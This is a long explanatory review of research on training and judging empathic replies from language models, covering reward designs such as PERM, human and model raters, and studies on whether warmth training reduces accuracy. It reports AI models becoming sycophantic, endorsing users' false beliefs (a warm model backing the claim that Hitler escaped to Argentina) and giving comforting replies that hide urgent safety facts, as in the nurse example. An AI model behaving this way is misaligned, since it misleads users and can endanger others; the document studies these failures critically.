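*PERM*, from January 2026, argues that a single score is too easy to satisfy. A grader that scores only the reply may reward warm but empty phrases, and one that scores only the user's reaction may reward whatever pleases them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues based their alternative on the "empathy cycle", which the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard described in 1981. In this cycle, a supporter takes in what someone is going through and expresses that understanding, and the other person then has to perceive it.

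The model in training writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini gives three main scores. "Resonation" measures how well the analysis identifies the emotion, its cause and any need the user has not mentioned. "Expression" measures how naturally and fittingly the reply conveys this understanding. "Reception" estimates how supported the user would probably feel.

The method combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Suppose a model analyses the situation well and writes a fluent, kind reply, but the reply misses what the recipient needed. It might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3:

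average = (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.70

harmonic mean = 3 ÷ (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.54

A reply that scored 0.7 on all three would get 0.70 by either method. The two replies therefore have the same average, but the balanced one has a clearly higher harmonic mean. Improving the weakest score also raises the harmonic mean the most. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 increases it from 0.54 to 0.64, while raising one of the 0.9s to 1.0 increases it only to 0.55.

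A fourth score represents a bystander, who judges whether the exchange is clear, relevant and free of repetition and flattery. This score lowers the reward by half its distance from 1 instead of entering the harmonic mean. A bystander score of 0.8 would reduce the reward for the reply above by 0.1, to 0.44. When the researchers removed this penalty, the model evidently gained warmth at the expense of usefulness. Its rating for warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its rating for practical emotional intelligence fell from 13.4 to 12.5.

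Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.6 on EQ-Bench3 when trained with all four scores, and 62.3 when trained with a leading general-purpose reward model, which scores replies of any kind. Removing the resonation score lowered the result the most, by 4.3 points, while removing the expression score lowered it by only 0.4. So in this experiment, rewarding the model for understanding the situation improved its result more than rewarding it for sounding empathetic.

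Sixty-eight people also compared replies. On situations from EmpatheticDialogues, they preferred PERM to the original model for empathy in 62.5% of comparisons, but were evenly split between PERM and the model trained with the general-purpose reward. On the harder situations from EQ-Bench3, they preferred PERM to the general-purpose reward model in 66.7% of comparisons for empathy and 72.2% for overall emotional intelligence. The margins of error were about ten percentage points. This evidence is better than RLVER's because people made the choices, but it shows a moderate improvement. During training, GPT-4o-mini still simulated the person receiving the reply. The method also trains on single replies, so it could not teach a model to ask Helen a question now so that it can give a better reply later.

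*PERM* also mentions several other reward-based methods. Partner, from 2021, uses small classifiers to grade the reply, and it left Qwen2.5-7B's overall score on EQ-Bench3 almost unchanged, at 59.7. EmpRL, from 2025, also grades the reply itself. Echo-N1 trains its grader on many pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair preferred to the other.

Training can also combine copying with rewards. *Empathy-R1* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this to train a model to answer the long, detailed posts that people write on Chinese counselling sites and forums. Its dataset contains 40,959 such posts with 168,470 human answers. The model, based on Qwen3-8B, writes out four stages of reasoning before it answers: the person's emotions and circumstances, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from the exchange, and how to respond.

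To teach this format, they fine-tuned the model on just 200 examples. People wrote the answers, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning. It read each post and its answer and made up a chain of reasoning that could connect them, which a psychology professional then checked. The examples therefore show plausible reasons for a good answer, which may not be the writer's own reasons.

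The second phase used reinforcement learning with two yes-or-no rewards. One was for including all four stages in the right format, regardless of their content. The other was for an answer that a separate model judged close enough to the post. That model had learned to distinguish counsellors' answers from answers with the wrong emotional tone, answers to other posts, and generic sentences that appeared throughout the collection. This reward directly discourages stock phrases, but it is the same for a passable answer as for an excellent one. If all four attempts at a post pass both tests, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from.

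Fine-tuning alone slightly lowered the model's average score on automatic measures, which mostly count words shared with human answers. Yao and colleagues found that fine-tuning also made the writing rigid. Rewards alone raised the average, and combining the two raised it most. The differences were small, and word overlap is weak evidence of whether an answer would comfort anyone.

The human evaluation was more favourable. Twenty members of the public ranked answers from six models to 100 posts, and they put Empathy-R1 first 44.3% of the time. Yao and colleagues describe this as nearly four times the rate of the closest competitor, but in their own results the runner-up's rate was 16.3%, so the ratio was 2.7. On posts from an older collection the lead was narrower, 37.5% to DeepSeek-R1's 28.0%. The rankers were also not the people who had written the posts.

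## Judging whether a reply is empathic

The people who wrote the posts might have ranked Empathy-R1's answers differently from the twenty members of the public, and an experienced counsellor might have disagreed with both groups, because each would have different evidence to go on.

### Who can judge a reply

| Source of the verdict | What it is based on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The system that wrote the reply | The conversation, and whatever the system can report about its own processing | Any check on whether the report is true |
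| An outside reader | The message and the reply | What the person meant, and how the reply felt |
| The recipient | Their own feelings and circumstances | What went on in the sender, and what will happen later |
| Another language model | The same text that an outside reader has | The same things, and it may share the writer's habits |
| Later outcomes | Whether the person's health or life improved | Which part of the conversation made the difference |

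A system's own account is the weakest evidence of whether its reply was empathic. If a user asks a chatbot whether it really understood, it produces a likely answer, just as it produced the reply. The steering experiments on Claude showed that a system's wording may also not show what influenced it.

The recipient is best placed to know how a reply felt. Lahnala and colleagues consider people's own accounts of their thoughts and feelings more accurate than a third party's interpretation, though they add that the person may have described the situation badly in the first place. Patients and doctors may also mean different things by empathy. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) cites research in which laypeople tended to define a clinician's empathy by the quality of the whole relationship, while physicians concentrated more on their own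 emotions.

Most studies have nevertheless used outside readers, because they are easy to recruit and can compare many replies in an hour.

### Doctors and a chatbot on Reddit

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study, came out five months after the release of ChatGPT. It used 195 questions that physicians had answered on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified medical credentials answer strangers' questions. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT and deleted giveaways such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" from its replies. Three health professionals then read each pair of replies in random order, chose the better one and rated both from 1 to 5.

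The evaluators preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. Its replies averaged 3.65 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.15. In one case, a person who had swallowed a toothpick asked about the risk of dying. The physician said that many people swallow razor blades and toothpicks without trouble, and advised going to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed. The chatbot called the worry natural, explained what could go wrong and how unlikely it was, and told the person to try not to worry. The physician's reply scored 2.00 for empathy and the chatbot's scored 4.33.

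The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's 211. Ayers and colleagues knew that raters might mistake length for empathy, so they repeated the comparison with only the longer physician replies. The chatbot's share of preferences fell to 71.4% against replies above the median length and to 62.0% against the longest quarter. But replies in the longest quarter could be as short as 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168. The comparison shows that length mattered, but not what would have happened if the lengths had been equal.

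The study had other weaknesses. The raters were among the paper's own authors, and no patients rated the replies. No one separately checked whether the replies were accurate. The physicians were unpaid volunteers on a public forum, who may have seen their job as giving a quick opinion.

Ruben and colleagues repeated the comparison with laypeople, using 65 of the same questions. Each of 1,454 Americans read one question and one reply, imagining that they had asked the question. The chatbot still scored higher, 3.25 to 2.60, but the gap was less than half as large as in the professionals' ratings. Eleven students who did not know that a chatbot was involved also rated the replies on 13 features, on a scale from 1 to 3. The chatbot's replies contained more validation and reassurance, but the largest difference was in how rushed the writer seemed, with physicians scoring 2.42 and the chatbot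 1.11. Some of what readers called empathy may therefore have been the impression that someone had taken time over the reply, which a chatbot can give more easily than a doctor with patients waiting.

Newer models have kept their lead over physicians. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric*, which introduced the OMNI rubric in October 2026, assessors rated replies to health questions from Reddit in ten areas, including empathy. More than 90% of their empathy ratings for Gemini 2.5 Pro were favourable. GPT-5 did less well, and physicians' replies did worse than either model's.

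### Crisis volunteers and other professionals

A fairer comparison would use people who were trying to comfort someone. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. The researchers wrote ten short first-person accounts, five of happy events and five of unhappy ones. For the first two experiments, ten online workers replied to every account, and the researchers kept the replies of the best five workers. For the other two, five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line wrote the replies. GPT-4 also wrote five replies to each account, and the researchers used all of them, so any selection favoured the humans.

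Participants rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how compassionate it was. In the first experiment with the crisis volunteers, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47. The gap was wider for unhappy events than for happy ones. In the final experiment, participants also rated how understanding, validating and caring the replies were. GPT-4's lead was largest for caring, at 3.24 to 2.69.

But the volunteers normally work by telephone, where they can hear a caller's breathing change, leave a silence, or ask a question and build on the answer. In the experiments, they had to write one message to a person who would never reply. Raters judged their messages no better than those of the selected amateurs, which suggests that the task did not draw much on their training. The results are good evidence that GPT-4 wrote better comforting paragraphs, but the experiments did not test whether it would do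 better on a crisis call.

In medicine, Howcroft and colleagues combined the studies published up to November 2024. Chatbots were rated more empathic in 13 of 15, and dermatologists in the other two. To pool results from different rating scales, they divided the gap between the average ratings in each study by the typical spread of those ratings. The resulting standardised mean difference was 0.87 in favour of the chatbots across the 13 studies with usable figures. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would then be rated above a randomly chosen human one about 73% of the time. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a similar difference of 1.02 from four studies.

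The average conceals enormous variation, nearly all of which reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance:

| Who wrote the human replies | Chatbot's advantage | Something particular about the study |
|---|---|---|
| Staff answering patients' complaints | 2.08 | Complaints about hospital departments |
| Physicians on Reddit | 1.91 | The 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues |
| Clinic staff answering their own patients | 0.48 | Access to patients' records |
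| Neurologists | 0.15 | The only validated empathy scale, but just four patient emails |
| Dermatologists answering their own patients | −0.99 | Access to patients' records |

Only two of the fifteen studies involved professionals replying to their own patients, and the chatbot had a modest lead in one and trailed in the other. The one study with a properly tested questionnaire found hardly any difference. Two or three studies can't establish a pattern, but these are the closest to ordinary care, and they favor chatbots far less than the pooled figure does. Reply length also matters. In a study of questions about breast reconstruction, medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies above those of the surgical team, but when ChatGPT had to be brief, its lead was no longer statistically significant.

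All fifteen studies also used outside raters. Almost none of these raters were told who had written each reply, but they may well have guessed. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of advice about medicines, three evaluators with different levels of experience tried to identify 70 chatbot replies. Two identified all 70, and the third missed one.

### The label effect

Guessing matters because people value the same text less when they believe that a machine wrote it. Ruben and colleagues measured this directly by varying both the real author of a reply and the author they named to participants. These are the average empathy ratings:

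| Real author | Participants believed a chatbot wrote it | Participants believed a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Crediting a physician raised the rating of the chatbot's text by 0.35 points and the physician's by 0.25. Changing the text made a difference of about one point, so the wording mattered roughly three times as much as the label. The best-rated combination was a chatbot's reply under a doctor's name, which could give clinics that use software to write messages an incentive to credit them to doctors. However, the researchers excluded participants who misremembered the stated author, and twice as many of those who remained had been told "physician" as "chatbot". If the exclusions caused that imbalance, the groups may differ in more than the label.

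Ovsyannikova and colleagues found a larger effect. When participants did not know who wrote each reply, they rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points higher than the crisis volunteers' and picked GPT-4's reply 74% of the time. When the replies were accurately labeled, the difference fell to 0.38 points and participants picked GPT-4's reply 62% of the time.

These readers were judging letters to someone else, or pretending to be the patient. In an experiment by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak of the University of Southern California, participants received replies to what they had written themselves. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024) reports that AI-generated messages made participants feel more heard than messages from people did, but that they felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. When the labels were accurate, participants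 felt equally heard by AI and by people. The label seems to have mattered more to these real recipients than to Ruben's participants, who only imagined being patients, although the human writers in the two studies were also very different.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports the largest set of experiments. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations of their own and received replies. AI generated all the replies, but some were labelled as human. Participants rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Even suspecting that a person had used AI to help write a reply lowered their ratings. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. This makes sense because "my heart aches for you" is a claim about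 the writer, while "your brother left you to do all of it" is equally true whoever writes it.

Rubin and colleagues also let people choose whom to hear from, and those who wanted emotional engagement consistently chose a human. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, by Joshua Wenger, Daryl Cameron and Michael Inzlicht, reports a similar preference. In the crisis-line experiments, which Inzlicht also worked on, participants preferred GPT-4 even when they knew it was an AI, but they were choosing between two texts they had already read. Someone can think the chatbot's reply is better and still want to hear from a person, just as a parent may prefer a child's clumsy birthday card to a printed one.

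Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people see AI as unable to feel, care or be invested in a relationship, all qualities that make support effective. Rating studies cannot settle whether people are right to discount a machine's reply for this reason, because that is a philosophical question. For practical purposes, the ratings to use are those of honestly labelled replies, since only these apply to a service that tells its users the truth.

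### Language models as judges

Developers who need to judge thousands of replies usually use a language model. Older automatic measures, such as word overlap, were worse. Tahir, Shah and Abu-Khalaf (2023) argue in *Artificial Empathy Classification* that such measures fail to measure empathy and often disagree with human ratings.

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges on 200 conversations in which one party describes a problem and a human tries to help. Three communication experts, a changing group of crowd workers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 questions from four existing or new rating schemes. There is no correct answer to "Did the supporter validate their partner's emotions?", so the researchers first measured how far the experts agreed with one another.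 They used weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A one-point disagreement lowers kappa less than a four-point disagreement.

The table gives the medians over all 21 questions and the results for five of them. The language model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What they rated | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
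|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 questions (median) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Gemini appears to match the experts, but the comparison slightly favors it. The first column compares one expert with another. The second compares Gemini with the median of all three experts, which is steadier than any single expert's rating and so easier to agree with. The crowd workers were also compared with the median, and Gemini did far better than they did. An hour of training did not bring crowd workers up to the experts' level on one of the schemes.

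Agreement was highest for things that are easy to see in the text, such as questions and advice. Gemini did worst at detecting dismissal of emotions, which is probably the failure a developer would most want to catch. In one conversation, a supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts classed this as dismissive because it treats a person's own trouble as something everybody has. One crowd worker agreed, while others saw the remark as validation, encouragement to say more or a sign of understanding. Gemini agreed with the experts about much of that conversation, but judging by its score over the whole collection, it usually could not tell which supporters they would call dismissive.

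Matching experts may also be the wrong target. In one scheme, the people who had received the support also rated it. On six of its nine questions, the crowd agreed with them more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowd workers both rated generously, which would make their scores similar without any shared insight. That may be true, but if experts and recipients disagree about whether a reply made someone feel understood, there is no obvious reason to assume the experts are right.

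Language models can also be biased toward longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took answers containing lists, had a model rephrase the items, and added the rephrased items to the lists, making the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude judged the padded version better in over 90% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in about 9%. Those models have since been replaced, and a newer judge may resist this particular trick, but length may still influence its judgments, as it seems to influence those of human professionals.

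Warm wording is a subtler problem. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations with ChatGPT, once with the original replies and once with the replies rewritten in a warm tone. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to people seeking counselling:

| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm rewrites |
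|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

The warm version of each model scored about a point higher, although it had not seen any additional conversations. This shows that a developer can raise an empathy score a lot through tone. It does not prove that GPT-4o was wrong, because warmer replies may really be better for someone in distress. Shi and colleagues complain that many automatic evaluators rely on shallow signs of warmth. They trained their own evaluators on more varied texts and compared them with people's preferences, but those people were still judging the text, as in any user study of written replies.

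### A reply that scores well and helps badly

Suppose a nurse writes to a chatbot after a night shift. She has realised that she gave a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug. He seemed fine when she left. She hasn't told anyone, and her hands are shaking.

One possible reply says that this sounds terrifying, that anyone could slip after eleven hours on their feet, and that her fear shows how much she cares about her patients. It tells her she doesn't have to decide anything tonight, and asks what she is thinking. Another tells her to call the ward at once with the drug, the dose and the time, because the patient may need treatment, and offers to help her afterwards to write down what happened.

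The rating scheme that Kumar and colleagues developed has six questions, each scored from 1 to 5. With invented but plausible ratings, the replies might compare like this:

| Question | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Validates her emotions | 5 | 1 |
| Encourages her to say more | 5 | 1 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 4 | 2 |
| Gives unsolicited advice (lower is better) | 1 | 5 |
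| Shifts the focus to the supporter (lower is better) | 1 | 1 |
| Dismisses her emotions (lower is better) | 1 | 3 |

The first reply wins easily, but the patient could die because of it. It is also very bad for the nurse, who would find it much harder to explain in the morning why she had said nothing. An outside reader thinking about tone might not notice either harm, and a language model given the six questions would probably produce much the same table. The nurse might prefer the first reply at the time, because it gives her permission to put off a phone call she dreads.

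This is a failure of construct validity. The scheme measures a supportive manner, which in most conversations is a reasonable guide to whether someone is being empathic. People who describe a bad day often don't want instructions, and research by Yin and colleagues suggests that practical suggestions may do less to make someone feel heard. The scheme fails here because the nurse's feelings are about something she can still change. Someone who understood why she was shaking would know that reassurance could not help for long while the patient was in danger. The second reply shows more understanding of her situation but is rated lower. A good friend would say something kind in one sentence and then give her the telephone number.

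Real raters also sometimes put a reply's manner ahead of its information. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, one person asked about a headache, a sore neck and a lump on the head after running into a metal bar. The physician listed the danger signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list with a good deal of explanation. The three professionals rated the physician's information slightly higher, at 4.67 to 4.33, but all three preferred the chatbot's reply, which they rated twice as high for empathy.

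Adding "Was this good for the person?" to the questionnaire would help a little, but raters can only guess at the answer, so researchers also need to follow up with people after the conversation.

### What trials add

In ordinary health care, patients of empathic clinicians tend to do better. The 2026 review protocol by Howcroft and colleagues cites evidence linking empathy to trust and engagement, and a lack of empathy to avoiding care. These links don't prove that empathy helps, since patients who recover may remember their doctors as kinder.

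In *Components of placebo effect* (2008), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues separated the manner of care from its content. They divided 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome into three groups. The first stayed on a waiting list, the second had sham acupuncture from a practitioner who said very little, and the third had the same sham treatment from one who was warm, listened actively and expressed confidence. After three weeks, 28% of the first group, 44% of the second and 62% of the third reported adequate relief. The needles did not enter the skin in either treatment group, so the difference between 44% and 62% came from how the practitioner behaved. However, empathy was only part of that behaviour, and the relief was self-reported.

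Trials of chatbots have mostly measured whether users' symptoms improve, rather than whether the replies are empathic. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a language model fine-tuned on therapy conversations. They gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder access to it for four weeks, and put 104 others on a waiting list. On a depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, participants with depression improved by 6.1 points on average with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. Most of the difference remained a month later. Participants also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

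The Therabot trial is much better evidence of benefit than any rating of a single reply. But the comparison group was on a waiting list and received no attention, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from empathic replies and how much from the exercises, the daily routine or the expectation of getting better. A blunt version of Therabot that taught the same techniques might have helped as much, or people might soon have stopped using it. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which ordinary chatbot users can't count on.

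Only one of the fifteen studies Howcroft and colleagues reviewed was a randomised trial. In it, a language model under human supervision answered patients' questions at a hospital reception desk, and its replies were rated 0.79 standard deviations more empathic than the nurses'. Random assignment made the comparison fairer, but outside raters judged empathy from written transcripts, so the trial did not show whether patients benefited from the empathy. The reviewers conclude that the clinical importance of chatbots' higher ratings remains uncertain.

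A longer trial of general-purpose chatbots gives some reason for caution. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, though they also tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all the conditions, the people who used it most were lonelier and saw less of other people. The researchers did not control how much anyone used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

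## Whether training for empathy makes a model less truthful

Training chatbots to comfort people may also make them less accurate. The nurse who gave the wrong dose needed to hear something unwelcome, and a model trained to please might not tell her. Two studies from 2026 have conflicting findings on whether a kinder manner causes such failures.

### One message and three replies

Suppose a woman writes that she has been low for weeks and now has flu. She has promised to take her mother to her first chemotherapy session on Monday, and she thinks she will be better by then because she has found some old antibiotics. She is wrong, because antibiotics don't work on viruses like flu.

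| Kind of reply | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Warm | Oh, you poor thing, flu on top of everything else! Antibiotics won't help, I'm afraid, but plenty of rest and hot drinks will. We'll get you through this! |
| Sycophantic | Yes, the antibiotics should have you better by Monday. |
| Empathic | Antibiotics don't work on flu, and you could still be infectious on Monday, which would be risky for your mum. I know you promised to be there. Could someone else drive her while you keep her company by phone? |

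The warm reply is friendly and accurate, but it leaves out the mother. The sycophantic reply isn't warm. The empathic reply is plainer than the warm one, but it takes account of the promise and of what the woman would most regret, infecting her mother. A friendly message that agreed about the antibiotics would be both warm and sycophantic, and she would probably like it best. The dispute is whether training a model to be warm makes it more likely to write that message.

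### Five models trained on warm replies

The main evidence that training for empathy makes a model less truthful comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the facts, and fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer. The training targeted tone, so it did not specifically teach the models to understand anyone better.

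The researchers gave the original and warm models questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o marked. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in trivia (4.9).

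The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to about 5 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) gives the example of a user who thinks Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that Hitler had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm one invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified American documents supported the idea.

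The Nature paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which seems to contradict the average of 7.43. The detailed results in an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), may explain the difference. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
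|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

With the other kinds of remark included, there were 90 combinations of model and message. The loss was at least 10 points in 32 of them but never reached 30, and 28 of the 32 involved Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. So the range in the abstract fits the worst third of the combinations, while the averages include all of them. GPT-4o never lost much more than 8 points, so the effect may be smaller in more capable models, though one model is weak evidence for that.

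In their press release, Rocher and colleagues describe the result as 10 to 30 *per cent* more mistakes, which is a different measure from percentage points. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, the increase is 10 percentage points, but the model makes 50% more mistakes. The average relative increase across tasks in the Nature paper was about 60%.

### The control with cold replies

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth was responsible for the rise in errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

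The most important check was to train three of the models again, on the same conversations in a cold style. GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the friendliness from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had accidentally dropped some facts, the cold replies would lack them too, and the cold models should also have become less accurate. They mostly did not become less accurate. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models', and were lower than the warm models' in every condition.

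This is good evidence that the style of the training replies matters. The comparison is less well controlled for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to train its cold version with smaller adjustments to keep the training stable. They also acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. For example, the cold replies were direct and concise, and training on them may have helped the models answer factual questions. That improvement could have hidden some damage from the fine-tuning itself.

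### The control with unaltered replies

Shi and colleagues argue that the missing comparison is with a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged. They trained a version of each of their three models this way, and these versions scored about a point lower on counselling replies than those trained on warm rewrites. The table shows how each kind of training changed the three models' scores, in percentage points.

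| Test | Llama 3.1, unaltered | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, unaltered | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, unaltered | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Medical questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| Honesty (MASK) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| Mathematics | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |

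MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. For example, one item is an instruction to write a persuasive article claiming that the 1969 Moon landing was a hoax.

Training on ordinary replies did about as much damage as training on warm ones, and for DeepSeek-R1 it did more. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the losses to differences between the training data and the tests. The training conversations run over several turns and cover many kinds of requests, whereas the tests mostly consist of single questions with definite answers. A model that adapts to the conversations can get worse at the tests. The replies also came from an early version of ChatGPT, and copying them may have made newer models worse.

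The results do not rule out warmth as a partial cause of the losses. On trivia, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each lost 4 points more than the versions trained on unaltered replies. Shi and colleagues conclude that both the data and the choice of tone contributed.

Their experiment also could not show much about whether warm training increases sycophancy. They used 900 multiple-choice questions on philosophy, politics and language research, each with a profile of a user who holds a particular opinion. Before any training, Llama already chose the user's answer 96% of the time, so that figure could hardly have risen, and warm training left it almost unchanged. Ibrahim and colleagues tested false beliefs about facts. Their original models still answered most of those questions correctly, so their accuracy had plenty of room to fall.

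### Matching the tone to the task

If a shift in the data causes the damage, training examples that resemble the tests should prevent much of it. Shi and colleagues put together 4,803 examples from ten sources and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies. One set was warm throughout. In the other, the tone depended on the source:

- direct for mathematics, logic and legal questions
- firm for questions designed to invite sycophancy
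- professional for medicine and safety
- warm for emotional support

Most of the losses shrank or disappeared, even with uniformly warm replies. Llama's scores on trivia, common misconceptions and medical questions did not change, and the other two models lost at most 3 points on any of these. These results support the idea that unsuitable training data caused much of the earlier damage.

Honesty was the exception. Uniform warmth lowered the MASK score of all three models:

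| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone matched to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The warm and firm replies answered the same messages, so subject matter can't explain why the warm models scored 7 to 29 points below the others. This appears to conflict with the paper's title, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. However, GPT-4o wrote both sets of replies from scratch, and it may have contradicted users in the firm ones where it gave in to them in the warm ones. In that case, the models learned from the content of the replies as well as their tone. The MASK test also has only 125 items, so Qwen3's 9-point drop amounts to about eleven answers.

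Matching the tone made the models slightly less sycophantic. Llama improved the most, but it still sided with the user about 90% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, and their results differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues. On trivia, the original Llama lost 4 points when the remarks were added and the warm version lost 5, while the original DeepSeek-R1 lost 4 and its warm version lost 1. On medical reasoning, the original Llama fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering, while the warm version lost only 4 points. Warm training therefore did not consistently make these models more vulnerable to emotional messages, although the researchers used different training data from the Nature study.

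### Rewarding empathy directly

So far, the training had mostly taught models to sound friendly. In a smaller experiment, Shi and colleagues used the reward from *PERM*, which also covers how well a model analyses the user's situation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with it and compared the model before and after:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling replies (1 to 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
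| Trivia | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty (MASK) | 26% | 20% |
| Answers that did not side with the user | 3.6% | 3.1% |

GPT-4o rated the replies as more empathic than before, but they were just as sycophantic. This is unsurprising because nothing in the reward specifically penalised false agreement. The judge's accuracy rating was a minor part of the reward, but the judge had no correct answers to compare the replies with.

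This experiment comes closest to answering whether training for *empathy* makes a model less truthful, but it is also the weakest of the experiments. It used only one model and one training run. It also had no control trained on the same emotional conversations with a different reward, so Shi and colleagues' objection to the Nature study applies here too.

### An experiment that would decide between the explanations

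Comparing warm training with cold training shows whether the style of the replies matters when the conversations are the same, but not whether warmth does harm or coldness does good. The other control, training on unaltered replies, shows whether the conversations do damage without any change of style. Warmth could still do further damage, which would be especially hard to rule out on tests where scores have little room to fall further.

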